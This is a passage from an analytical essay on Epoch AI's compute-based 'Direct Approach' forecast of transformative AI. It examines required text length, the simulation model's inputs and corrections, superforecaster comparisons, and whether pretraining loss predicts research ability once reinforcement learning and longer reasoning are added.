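These results make it unclear which judge the forecast should use. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools, and one commercial detector, Pangram, was about as accurate as Russell's expert panel. With a perfect detector, the slowdown is 1, and the refitted law gives a requirement of about 10^38 FLOP for an average paper, compared with 10^28.6 at Epoch's median slowdown. But much of that extra compute would go into imitating habits of style. To forecast research ability, the relevant judge is a scientist who ignores style and looks for bad reasoning. None of these experiments measured that judge's slowdown, and Russell and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about scientific papers.

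### How long must the text be?

Barnett and Besiroglu thought the required length might be even more uncertain than the scaling law. The 80% range in Epoch's poll was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, or from 3 pages to more than 300. Under the refitted law, the compute required at the two ends of this range differs by more than eleven orders of magnitude.

The staff started from the length of a typical scientific manuscript, but the poll's median was nearly four times the 5,600 tokens of an average paper. This may be because they were thinking about AI that could transform the economy, which might have to sustain longer projects than an average paper. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a short proof can take more thought than a long survey.

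When Barnett presented the method online in 2023, he suggested a length of 3,000 to 10,000 words. One reader questioned whether the finished paper was the right thing to measure. The equations that describe nature are short, but a scientist has to keep far more in mind to find one. Papers likewise leave out most of the calculations, failed experiments and discarded drafts behind them. If a model had to produce all of this material as convincingly as a scientist, and the material was 100 times as long as the paper, the compute requirement would rise by another eleven orders of magnitude.

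Another reader drew the opposite conclusion, because scientists take vastly longer to produce a paper than a model takes to generate one. A model that could write a sound new paper straight off would therefore be far more capable than it needs to be. Letting the model work things out first would make the task easier. Its notes wouldn't have to look human, and they could contain mistakes as long as the model corrected them before writing the paper. So the length of a paper is a poor measure of the work, but the true requirement isn't necessarily higher than the estimate. Barnett replied that he was mainly trying to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he agreed that science takes more than that.

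Barnett and Besiroglu proposed testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go to get a better sense of what length to require. Researchers would choose a required number of moves for each game, use the method to estimate the compute needed to reach human level, and compare that estimate with the compute successful programs had used. If the method overestimated by a similar factor in all three games, they could correct the estimate for papers.

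Barnett and Besiroglu didn't run these tests, and the results would be hard to interpret. The strongest chess and Go programs learned largely by playing against themselves, not by imitating people, so a large gap might only show that imitation is an inefficient way to learn. Games also have clear rules and a definite result, which makes mistakes easier to find and correct than in research. And since the estimate depends only on the ratio of length to slowdown, if it were wrong we couldn't tell which of the two was off without also measuring how quickly expert players can distinguish a program's moves from a person's.

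## How does a compute estimate become a date?

Turning a compute requirement into a date requires a forecast of how much compute developers will have each year. In May 2023 Epoch released an interactive model that runs many simulations of future compute and counts how many of them pass the requirement by a given year. The first version gave a median year of 2036 for "transformative AI", and a later version gave 2029. Much of that shift came from a judgement about how to interpret the Direct Approach, not from new data.

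### From papers to an industrial revolution

Epoch AI defines transformative AI as AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution if people deployed it widely. To estimate the compute needed for transformative AI from the compute needed to write papers, one has to assume that a model able to write like a scientist can do a scientist's research, and that cheap automated research would greatly speed up economic growth.

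Barnett defended the first assumption in *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the 2023 post that introduced the method. He conceded that scientists also propose hypotheses, design experiments and collect data, but argued that if a paper is good, and free of fraud and statistical tricks, whatever produced it presumably did all of those things reliably. A reader replied that scientists spend so much on equipment because they can't check their ideas against reality by reading. Barnett agreed, and called the further step to transformative AI "questionable".

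For the second assumption, Barnett relied on growth economics. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, also from 2023, he uses an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. If software could do as much useful work per operation as a brain, spending 45% of world output on chips at 2023 prices would make the economy grow by more than 30% a year. But all the AI chips in the world in 2023 could perform at most about 10^22 operations per second, enough to run the equivalent of 10 million human workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3 billion. A developer could therefore train the AI years before it transformed the economy, and the interactive model estimates only when the training would happen.

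### Spending, hardware and algorithms

Each simulation draws a compute requirement at random from the Direct Approach's distribution. It then calculates, year by year,

effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain

The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given result. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement.

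Spending starts at $61 million, Epoch's estimate for the largest training run of 2023. It grows by a fixed percentage each year until it nears a ceiling, which Epoch put at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output (an 80% range), or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single run. Hardware starts at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. It improves as graphics chips improve in general and as manufacturers specialise them for AI, though specialisation can add at most a 250-fold gain. For algorithms, Epoch took the historical rate of progress in computer vision and multiplied it by a staff guess about how progress towards transformative AI would compare. The median multiplier was about 0.66. The limit on total algorithmic gains has a median of about 160,000-fold.

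A simplified calculation with one middle value for each input shows where the dates come from. In 2023, $61 million bought about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 9.6 orders of magnitude short of 10^35. In the model's appendix, spending adds 0.21 orders of magnitude a year, algorithms 0.37 and specialised chips 0.10. The appendix doesn't state a rate for general hardware progress, but *GATE* (2025), a later economic model by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, assumes 27.5% a year, which adds 0.11. Together these add about 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, so effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP after 12 years, in 2035. Epoch's full simulation gave 2036.

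The limits on spending and algorithmic progress give the forecast a long tail. Effective compute grows much more slowly once both are near their limits, so a simulation that hasn't met its compute requirement by then may take many more decades to do so. In the later version of the model, the probability of transformative AI is 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050, but only 91% by 2100.

Multiplying the three factors also assumes that a tenfold improvement in algorithms is exactly equivalent to ten times as many chips, whatever the model's size. *GATE* makes the same assumption but lists reasons to doubt it. A technique might halve the compute needed to train a tiny model but cut the compute for a huge one to a tenth. Some algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without adding many new ones.

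### Two adjustments to the requirement

The Direct Approach's distribution assigns some probability to compute requirements that developers had already met. An early version of the calculation didn't correct for this, and a reader noticed that it implied about a 12% chance that transformative AI already existed. That was slightly more than the chance that it would arrive between then and 2027.

One could delete all the probability below 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest run at the time, and scale up the rest. Barnett and Besiroglu rejected this because it leaves a cliff at 10^25. Anyone who has seen a run of that size fall far short should also doubt that a slightly bigger one would be enough. They admitted that they had no principled alternative, and used a Poisson process, a standard model of events that happen at random at some average rate. The rate is a power law in compute:

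expected arrivals per year = (C/T)^0.3

Here C is the compute of the largest run so far and T is the requirement. When C equals T, transformative AI arrives at a rate of once a year. With an exponent of 0.3, a run ten times larger only doubles the rate. Epoch chose the exponent to control how smoothly the correction fades out and did not estimate it from data.

The model then accounts for the absence of anything transformative during eight years with runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. If the requirement T were 10^25 FLOP, these periods would contribute 0.03, 0.50 and 1 expected arrivals, for a total of 1.53. The chance of seeing no arrival would then be e^(−1.53), or 22%. The same calculation gives 0.2% for a requirement of 10^23 and 95% for 10^30. Multiplying each requirement's prior probability by its chance of no arrival nearly eliminates the low values, reduces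 those just above 10^25 and leaves 10^35 almost unchanged.

The other adjustment is the 5/7 correction, which accounts for the Direct Approach being an upper bound. It reduces high requirements much more than low ones, lowering 10^35 FLOP by a factor of about 700, to 10^32.1, and 10^40 by a factor of about 20,000, to 10^35.7, but 10^27 by a factor of less than four. Epoch reasoned that the bound is unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high if models that predict text remain the dominant approach. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify 5/7 in particular, and Epoch gave no derivation. The correction also pulls every estimate towards the training compute developers had already reached. Applying it to the refitted scaling law's 10^32.6 FLOP for an average paper gives about 10^30.4.

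### Why the median moved from 2036 to 2029

The update log on the model's page shows when Epoch changed the inputs. The table repeats the simplified calculation for three sets of inputs. The final median comes from Epoch's page, and the other two from outside reports.

| Inputs | Requirement | Spending growth per year | Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | Simplified date | Model's median |
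|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10^35 | 34–91% | 0.35–0.75 | 2035 | 2036 |
| July 2023 | 10^32.1 | 34–91% | 0.21–0.65 | 2033 | 2033 |
| October 2023 | 10^32.1 | 146–246% | 0.24–0.78 | 2030 | 2029 |

Convergence Analysis recorded the median of 2033 without dating the version it came from, but the July inputs fit that median well. In July, Epoch introduced the 5/7 adjustment and replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with the slower rate from computer vision. With the May growth rates, the adjustment alone would move the simplified date from 2035 to about 2032, which is well over half of the total shift.

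In October Epoch raised its estimate of spending growth by switching from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant ones, which it considered sounder. This is an odd choice for a forecast of the largest run. The new range also barely overlaps with the 26% to 151% annual growth that the same page reports for 2015 to 2022. In the middle of the new range, and ignoring the ceiling, the largest run would cost about $80 billion by late 2029, compared with about $1.6 billion in the middle of the old range.

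The appendix still has the old numbers. Its average spending growth of 62.7% a year, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points, corresponds to the earlier range of 34% to 91%. Its rate of algorithmic progress matches the staff poll that Epoch dropped in July. A reader who rebuilds the model from the appendix will therefore get something close to the May version.

Two other discrepancies look like misprints. The page gives the scaling law's constant A as 306, whereas Hoffmann's team published 406. Using 306 would lower the compute requirement by a factor of about 2.3, which is small for this forecast. The formula for specialised chips takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, but it should take the smaller if 250 is meant as a limit. The printed formula would start every simulation with at least a 250-fold gain in hardware, which would bring the dates forward by two or three years.

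### What forecasters said when asked directly

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people spent four months forecasting and debating risks to humanity. Eighty were superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, and 89 were experts, about a third of whom worked in fields other than AI or existential risk. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to Epoch's model, so Hadshar and the institute put the forecasters' answers into the May 2023 version of the model.

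| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude per year | 0.35–0.75 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median year from the model | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 from the model | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 from the model | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Probability by 2070, asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

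Spending growth made the most difference, followed by algorithmic progress. The forecasters stopped updating their answers in October 2022, before Epoch published much of the research behind its own inputs. Some teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than Epoch's estimate for 2023.

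With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about 14 times the probability they gave when asked directly. One possible reason for the gap is that they answered a different question. The tournament defined transformative AI as a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, and having enough compute to train an AI model doesn't guarantee that.

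But the definition can't explain most of the gap. Barnett used an even higher threshold for his personal forecast in 2023 (a 30% rise in world output or energy use, or a collapse of the human population below one billion) and still gave 66% by 2070. If both groups had accepted the rest of the model, the superforecasters' answers would imply at most a 7% chance that sufficient compute leads to such growth in time, and the experts' answers would imply about 25%.

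The forecasters may well have rejected the rest of the model instead. Hadshar replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithms, and kept Epoch's compute requirement. Someone who thinks the true requirement is 10^45 FLOP, or that no amount of text prediction produces a scientist, can consistently accept fast growth in compute and still answer 3.75%. The forecasters may also never have checked whether their answers were consistent. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the disagreement about transformative AI was mostly not about trends in compute, since adopting the forecasters' views on those trends closed only about a third of the gap between Epoch's 76% and the superforecasters' 3.75%.

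### How much the answer depends on the guesses

Sempere, who reviewed the method before its release, called it elegant and wondered why earlier forecasting reports hadn't thought of it. But in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, he expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether scaling laws continue. He also suggested that a formula with so many adjustable constants could fit almost any data. Because models learn from texts people have already written, he wondered whether texts containing new discoveries could satisfy the method's statistical assumptions. He recommended publishing the report because even readers who didn't think it could support a forecast by itself could use it as an input to other forecasts.

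Convergence Analysis tested how much the guesses affect the median date, starting from the version with a median of 2033. Epoch's 80% range for the slowdown factor ran from 6.6 to 433. Narrowing it to between 5 and 100 moved the median to 2039, and assuming very perceptive judges, with a slowdown of 2 to 5, moved it to 2076. Requiring text ten times as long moved it to 2057. Changes in the other direction had little effect. The earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025, because the model already assumes that training runs of 10^25 FLOP had not been enough.

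The scaling law's constants also affect the date. Convergence Analysis tested this in Epoch's notebook, a related program with somewhat different assumptions and later dates. When it replaced the original Chinchilla constants with refitted ones, the median moved from 2054 to 2044 and the probability by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. The medians across all these tests ranged over half a century, though none of the tests used inputs that Convergence Analysis considered wildly implausible.

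### Compared with biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report combined six comparisons with biology, ranging from the computation in a human lifetime to that of evolution. The resulting distribution of compute requirements spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised the report for this spread and for its many free variables. They also said it was hard to test because it made predictions only about human-level AI and no earlier developments.

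Their own method is better in the last respect because it predicts how long a text any model can sustain, including existing models, and experiments could measure the slowdown factor. Barnett also objected that Cotra used single values for progress in algorithms and hardware prices, whereas Epoch's model varies both.

The Direct Approach doesn't clearly give a narrower range. With Hoffmann's constants held fixed, the Epoch staff's distributions for text length and slowdown give an 80% range of about 10^25 to 10^43 FLOP, or 18 orders of magnitude. The 5/7 adjustment narrows this to 13, but it is based on judgement rather than better measurement. Epoch's inputs therefore don't support one commenter's claim that the approach narrows the requirement to less than 10 orders of magnitude.

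Epoch's model also varies the scaling exponents, with a standard deviation of 0.05 each. For an average paper and a slowdown of 10, lowering β by 0.05 raises the requirement from 10^35.3 to 10^39.4 FLOP, and raising it by 0.05 lowers the requirement to 10^32.4. These figures exaggerate the effect, because a real fit would adjust the other constants too. Barnett claimed only that his method slightly reduced the true uncertainty compared with Cotra's.

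The two forecasts differ only in the compute requirement, which both compare with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. One commenter called this breakdown the "useful core" of Cotra's report. Users can put Cotra's requirement into Epoch's model, or Barnett's into another model. The same commenter entered Barnett's central range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP into a model by Tom Davidson, in which AI gradually automates research and so speeds up its own development. The resulting dates ran from 2029 to 2044, or from 2027 to 2033 assuming research effort improves software twice as effectively.

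Epoch's interactive model extrapolates past trends and omits this feedback. With Davidson's default settings, full automation arrives around 2040, but removing the effects of partial automation delays it to 2053. Patel's Skeptic cares about scientific papers because of the prospect of automating AI research, so a forecast without this feedback leaves out the reason the threshold is supposed to matter.

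### What the authors and later models did with the number

Epoch warned that the interactive model's output did not represent its staff's overall view. In May 2023, Barnett's own forecast for transformative AI had a median of 2045, nine years later than the model's, and gave an 18% chance before 2030. He centred the compute requirement on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude. He expected transformative AI within 15 years if nothing got in the way, and moved the date back mainly to allow for regulation and errors in the model. He also treated 10^35 FLOP as an upper limit, writing that a model trained with less compute could probably pass as human over texts longer than a paper.

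According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett later gave 2035 to 2040 as his median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, a much lower threshold than 30%. Another participant said 2055 to 2060.

*GATE*, which Barnett and Besiroglu wrote with colleagues in 2025, takes its central compute requirement of 10^36.5 effective FLOP from Cotra rather than from the Direct Approach, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41. This figure is for automating essentially every task in the economy, a much broader goal than writing papers. Automation starts at about 10^30.6 FLOP with the default settings, and the share of tasks that AI can do then rises steadily with each order of magnitude of compute.

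*GATE* also lets developers compensate for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the model. By default, using 100 times as much compute to run the model can replace 10 times as much training compute, up to a limit of 100,000 times as much. At that limit, a model can do tasks that would otherwise need about 300 times its training compute. The Direct Approach has no equivalent, because it assumes that the model writes the paper in a single pass.

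More recent forecasters still use a compute requirement but estimate it from what models can do. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from time horizons, the length of programming task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It extrapolates them to the point where AI could replace a company's whole coding staff to infer the effective compute needed. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) combines time horizons with AI revenue and uplift, which is how much AI speeds up coding. It gives uplift the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to fully automated coding.

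## Does pretraining loss track the ability to do research?

The Direct Approach infers what a model can do from its pretraining loss. This works fairly well for models that have only been pretrained. But developers now train models much further with reinforcement learning (RL), which can greatly improve their abilities without changing their pretraining loss. Even before the effect of RL became clear, readers of Barnett's 2023 post doubted that predicting text had much to do with research.

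### New ideas and new observations

One reader objected that an important new paper goes beyond all existing papers, so it isn't a sample from their distribution. A model could match that distribution and still only repackage what is already known. Barnett called this a good point but replied that he was trying to measure how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long sequences, and cared less about whether it copied its training text exactly. He added that models like GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggested that they were learning the skills behind human writing.

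This reply works better for ordinary papers than for breakthroughs. Nearly every paper reports something new, so a judge who knows the literature could identify a model that only repeats old results. But breakthroughs are too rare to affect the average loss much. Suppose one paper in 1,000 contains a breakthrough, and a model imitates scientists perfectly except that it produces breakthroughs a tenth as often. That adds about 0.0014 nats to its loss over a whole paper, or 0.00000025 nats per token. With a slowdown factor of 10, the estimate requires a reducible loss of 0.0041 nats per token for an average paper, which is about 16,000 times larger. A model could therefore reach the target and still be far worse than scientists at producing breakthroughs.

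Barnett largely conceded the objection that science needs experiments as well as text. The reader who raised it thought a model could predict some experimental results from existing text, but wondered whether "irreducible" loss might become reducible once a model can observe the world. For example, if it can't be predicted from published text whether a new alloy will crack at a certain temperature, that uncertainty counts towards E, even though a laboratory could resolve it in an afternoon. The need for experiments matters less in AI research, where many experiments are programs that a model can run, than in fields such as medicine, where a trial can take years however much compute went into training the model.

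### Recall, reasoning and averages

Another commenter thought that perplexity doesn't distinguish recombining what one already knows from working out something new. The commenter suggested giving a model only the information Newton had before he found his laws of motion, to see whether it could discover them too. Both abilities lower the loss, so the average loss doesn't show which one improved. For example, a model needs a memorised fact to complete a sentence about the capital of Mongolia, but it may have to do some arithmetic to predict the last line of a calculation.

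OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code, so a model can't recite the test from memory. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on remarks by that model's developers, quotes one of them calling this code "a very good held out" test because it isn't on the internet. A model can still do well by knowing a lot about common programming habits, so the measurement doesn't fully separate knowledge from reasoning.

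Averaging is also a problem because a paper can fail on a single step. Over 5,600 tokens, the target of 0.0041 nats per token adds up to 23 nats, the total by which the model's predictions may differ from scientists' writing. If the difference is spread over thousands of slight variations in wording, the paper may be excellent. But if scientists always get a certain step right and the model gets it right one time in ten, that step adds only 2.3 nats. The target would therefore allow ten such steps in every paper, and the chance of getting all ten right would be one in 10 billion.

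Barnett and Besiroglu expect a judge to use mistakes like these to identify the model. But the figure of 23 nats is already based on a judge who misses nine-tenths of the evidence, and the failed steps may be part of what that judge misses.

Barnett told the reader who raised the novelty objection that he basically agreed with these criticisms but didn't find any of them devastating. He wanted something better than Cotra's comparisons with biology and thought he had probably succeeded. He also wrote in his post that the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI.

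### From loss to benchmark scores

One can test part of the link by checking whether loss predicts benchmark scores. A commenter on Barnett's post used the Chinchilla law to calculate the losses of various models and found that these losses correlated well with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

Researchers usually forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They first fit a curve from compute to loss, often using the loss on the benchmark's correct answers instead of on general text. They then fit a second curve, usually S-shaped, from loss to accuracy. Meta used this method for its 2024 Llama 3 models.

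Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors in the first stage carry over into the second and make the forecast worse. The team, based at Apple, proposes to skip loss and predict accuracy straight from compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores zero. If multiplying compute by some factor raises accuracy from 1% to 10%, multiplying by the same factor repeatedly then gives 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. Progress is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again near the top, as it often is on real benchmarks.

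Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and short programming problems. They fitted the formula to the runs that used up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the accuracy of larger ones. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on school mathematics, where they were least accurate.

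These results show that compute can predict abilities more useful than guessing the next token, without using loss. But the largest run used less than seven times as much compute as the runs used for fitting, whereas the estimate for papers extrapolates over eleven orders of magnitude. The researchers also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. If every existing model scores zero on a task, as could happen with a test of original research, there are no such runs to extrapolate from.

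Even when loss falls smoothly, benchmark scores can be erratic. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the probabilities models give to wrong answers. They studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with most of the rest spread over text that isn't among the choices. The model gets the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore also has to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale.

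*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting how well models perform as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Some predicted a score directly from compute or release date. Others used an intermediate measure, such as general performance across benchmarks or a rating based on human judgements. Those measures reflect everything a developer does to a model, while pretraining loss reflects only the first stage of training.

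### Equal loss, unequal ability

The clearest evidence that the later stages matter comes from OpenAI's own models. In December 2026 Anthropic compared the losses that OpenAI had published with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
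| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On a similar public index, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, which came out more than a year later, scores 150. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to RL. Anthropic's models show a smaller difference of the same kind. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

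GPT-4.5 fits the Direct Approach even less well. Its loss is lower than o3's, so its base model should be able to imitate human text for longer before a judge recognises the imitation. Yet GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 on the index.

The same table allows a rough guess at how much more pretraining compute would have matched the effect of the extra training. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote an OpenAI convention that each whole version number stands for 100 times as much compute, so GPT-4.5 should have had about ten times as much as GPT-4, whose loss was close to GPT-4o's. If a factor of ten produced the 10-point gain from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken a factor of about 150. This figure is crude because it is based on three models, and GPT-4o also benefited from better training after GPT-4. If the extra training reduced the compute needed for papers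 by the same factor, the refitted requirement of 10^32.6 FLOP would fall to about 10^30.4. Epoch's 5/7 correction gives the same result by coincidence.

Loss is still informative when combined with a model's release date. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A simple formula using the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in their ECI scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. The other half of the progress presumably came with lower loss.

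Ivanov got much the same result from web text, code and a mixture of other writing, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusual test. But he thinks it may not hold for the leading closed models. All 19 models were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump in ability when reasoning models first appeared.

### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning change

In RL, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the steps that led to good results more probable. If the base model solves a type of problem one time in ten, RL can raise that to nine times in ten without making the model any better at predicting other people's writing. Pretraining could achieve the same improvement, but only as a by-product of learning to predict everything in the text, including names, typing errors and matters of taste.

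Models can also get better results by using more compute when they answer. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and can recognise a correct solution, 22 independent attempts give it a 90% chance of finding one. Krajewski and colleagues found that, on programming problems, the chance of at least one success rose predictably with the number of attempts. Extra attempts can therefore partly substitute for pretraining, but they also make good pretraining more valuable, because they helped more when the model had used more training compute.

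Working on a single paper for a long time takes little compute compared with training. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP for each token it writes. If it wrote 10 million tokens of notes, calculations and drafts, almost 1,800 times the length of an average paper, it would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of GPT-4's assumed training compute. *GATE*, the economic model described earlier, assumes that extra answer-time compute can substitute for an increase in training compute of up to about 300 times.

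Reasoning before writing also lets a model work in the same order as a human author. Cao and Vempala's example of a sentence that states a large number's prime factors is very hard to complete from left to right. A model that makes notes can choose the primes, multiply them and then write the sentence. The notes don't help it predict someone else's sentence, because the number is already given. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model much better at writing technical text while hardly improving its loss.

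This fits Barnett and Besiroglu's description of their estimate as an upper bound. RL and longer reasoning reach competence with less compute than imitation does. Their success suggests that the bound is well above the true requirement, at least for some tasks, but doesn't show that the bound is correct, since nobody has trained a model that imitates whole papers this closely.

It is less clear whether RL gives a one-time saving or keeps making progress faster. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* presents the case for a one-time saving. RL started with much less compute than pretraining, so developers could scale it up quickly for a while. Once RL compute has caught up, this extra growth ends, leaving the long-term trend less than a year ahead of where it would have been.

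Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points to a longer-lasting effect. On three of four measures, reasoning models brought a sudden jump and then improved two to three times faster than earlier models. But all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and so provide the reward for RL. The fourth, based on machine-learning problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models.

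This matters because much research can't be checked automatically. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. RL may therefore have lowered the compute needed to write a proof or a program much more than the compute needed to choose a good research question.

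The capability indices have a similar weakness, because they are built from benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So o3's 22-point lead over GPT-4o is good evidence that loss misses a lot, but it doesn't mean that o3 was that much better at research.

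### Pachocki and Kaplan on what loss measures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes the case for loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing the intelligence" that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of text. On this view, RL and longer reasoning draw out abilities that pretraining created, so progress in pretraining is the key to understanding progress in AI.

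Pachocki supports this with OpenAI's record. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and the company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. These are total losses on OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with the 0.0041 nats in the Direct Approach without knowing that code's entropy.

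Pachocki also reports that letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity. This could mean that perplexity captures a basic ability that extra thinking can't replace, or equally that it leaves out whatever extra thinking adds, and both can be true. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 favours the second explanation. The finding that repeated attempts help better-trained models more gives some support to the first.

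Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 OpenAI paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had also proposed using loss to set common limits, which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan sees problems with that proposal, and two of them also affect forecasts.

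Pretraining loss has two weaknesses as a measure of research ability. The more serious is that it doesn't measure what a model gains from RL. The other is that developers can change the loss by arranging training or formatting the test differently, without changing the model's ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable. Ordinary technical choices, such as how text is split into tokens, also affect the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenization between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it is unclear whether the published losses correct for this.

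Kaplan's remaining worry is that if the limit stops developers from lowering loss any further, they will put more effort into RL, which he thinks may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also points out that companies can't compare their losses directly, because each measures them on its own code.

Pachocki and Kaplan both think that loss measures something real about pretrained models, though Pachocki wanted the limits to use other measurements as well. But a forecast of a paper-writing AI based only on loss would leave out a lot. Mowshowitz observes that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress over almost three years came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

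Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The Direct Approach tried to do this for one ability. OpenAI's figures don't directly test that attempt, but they show how much easier it is to predict a model's loss than to tell from the loss what the model can do.

### Why the trends broke at different times

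*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, showed that OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in early 2026. Capability indices did not start rising faster at the same time, as they should have if loss were a complete measure of ability. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist points out that the best ECI scores had already started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared and OpenAI's loss was nearly flat.

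Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note of 5 December 2026 in which three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model has hardly improved. Both ECI and METR's index let models write as much as they need, so the scores combine the two abilities.

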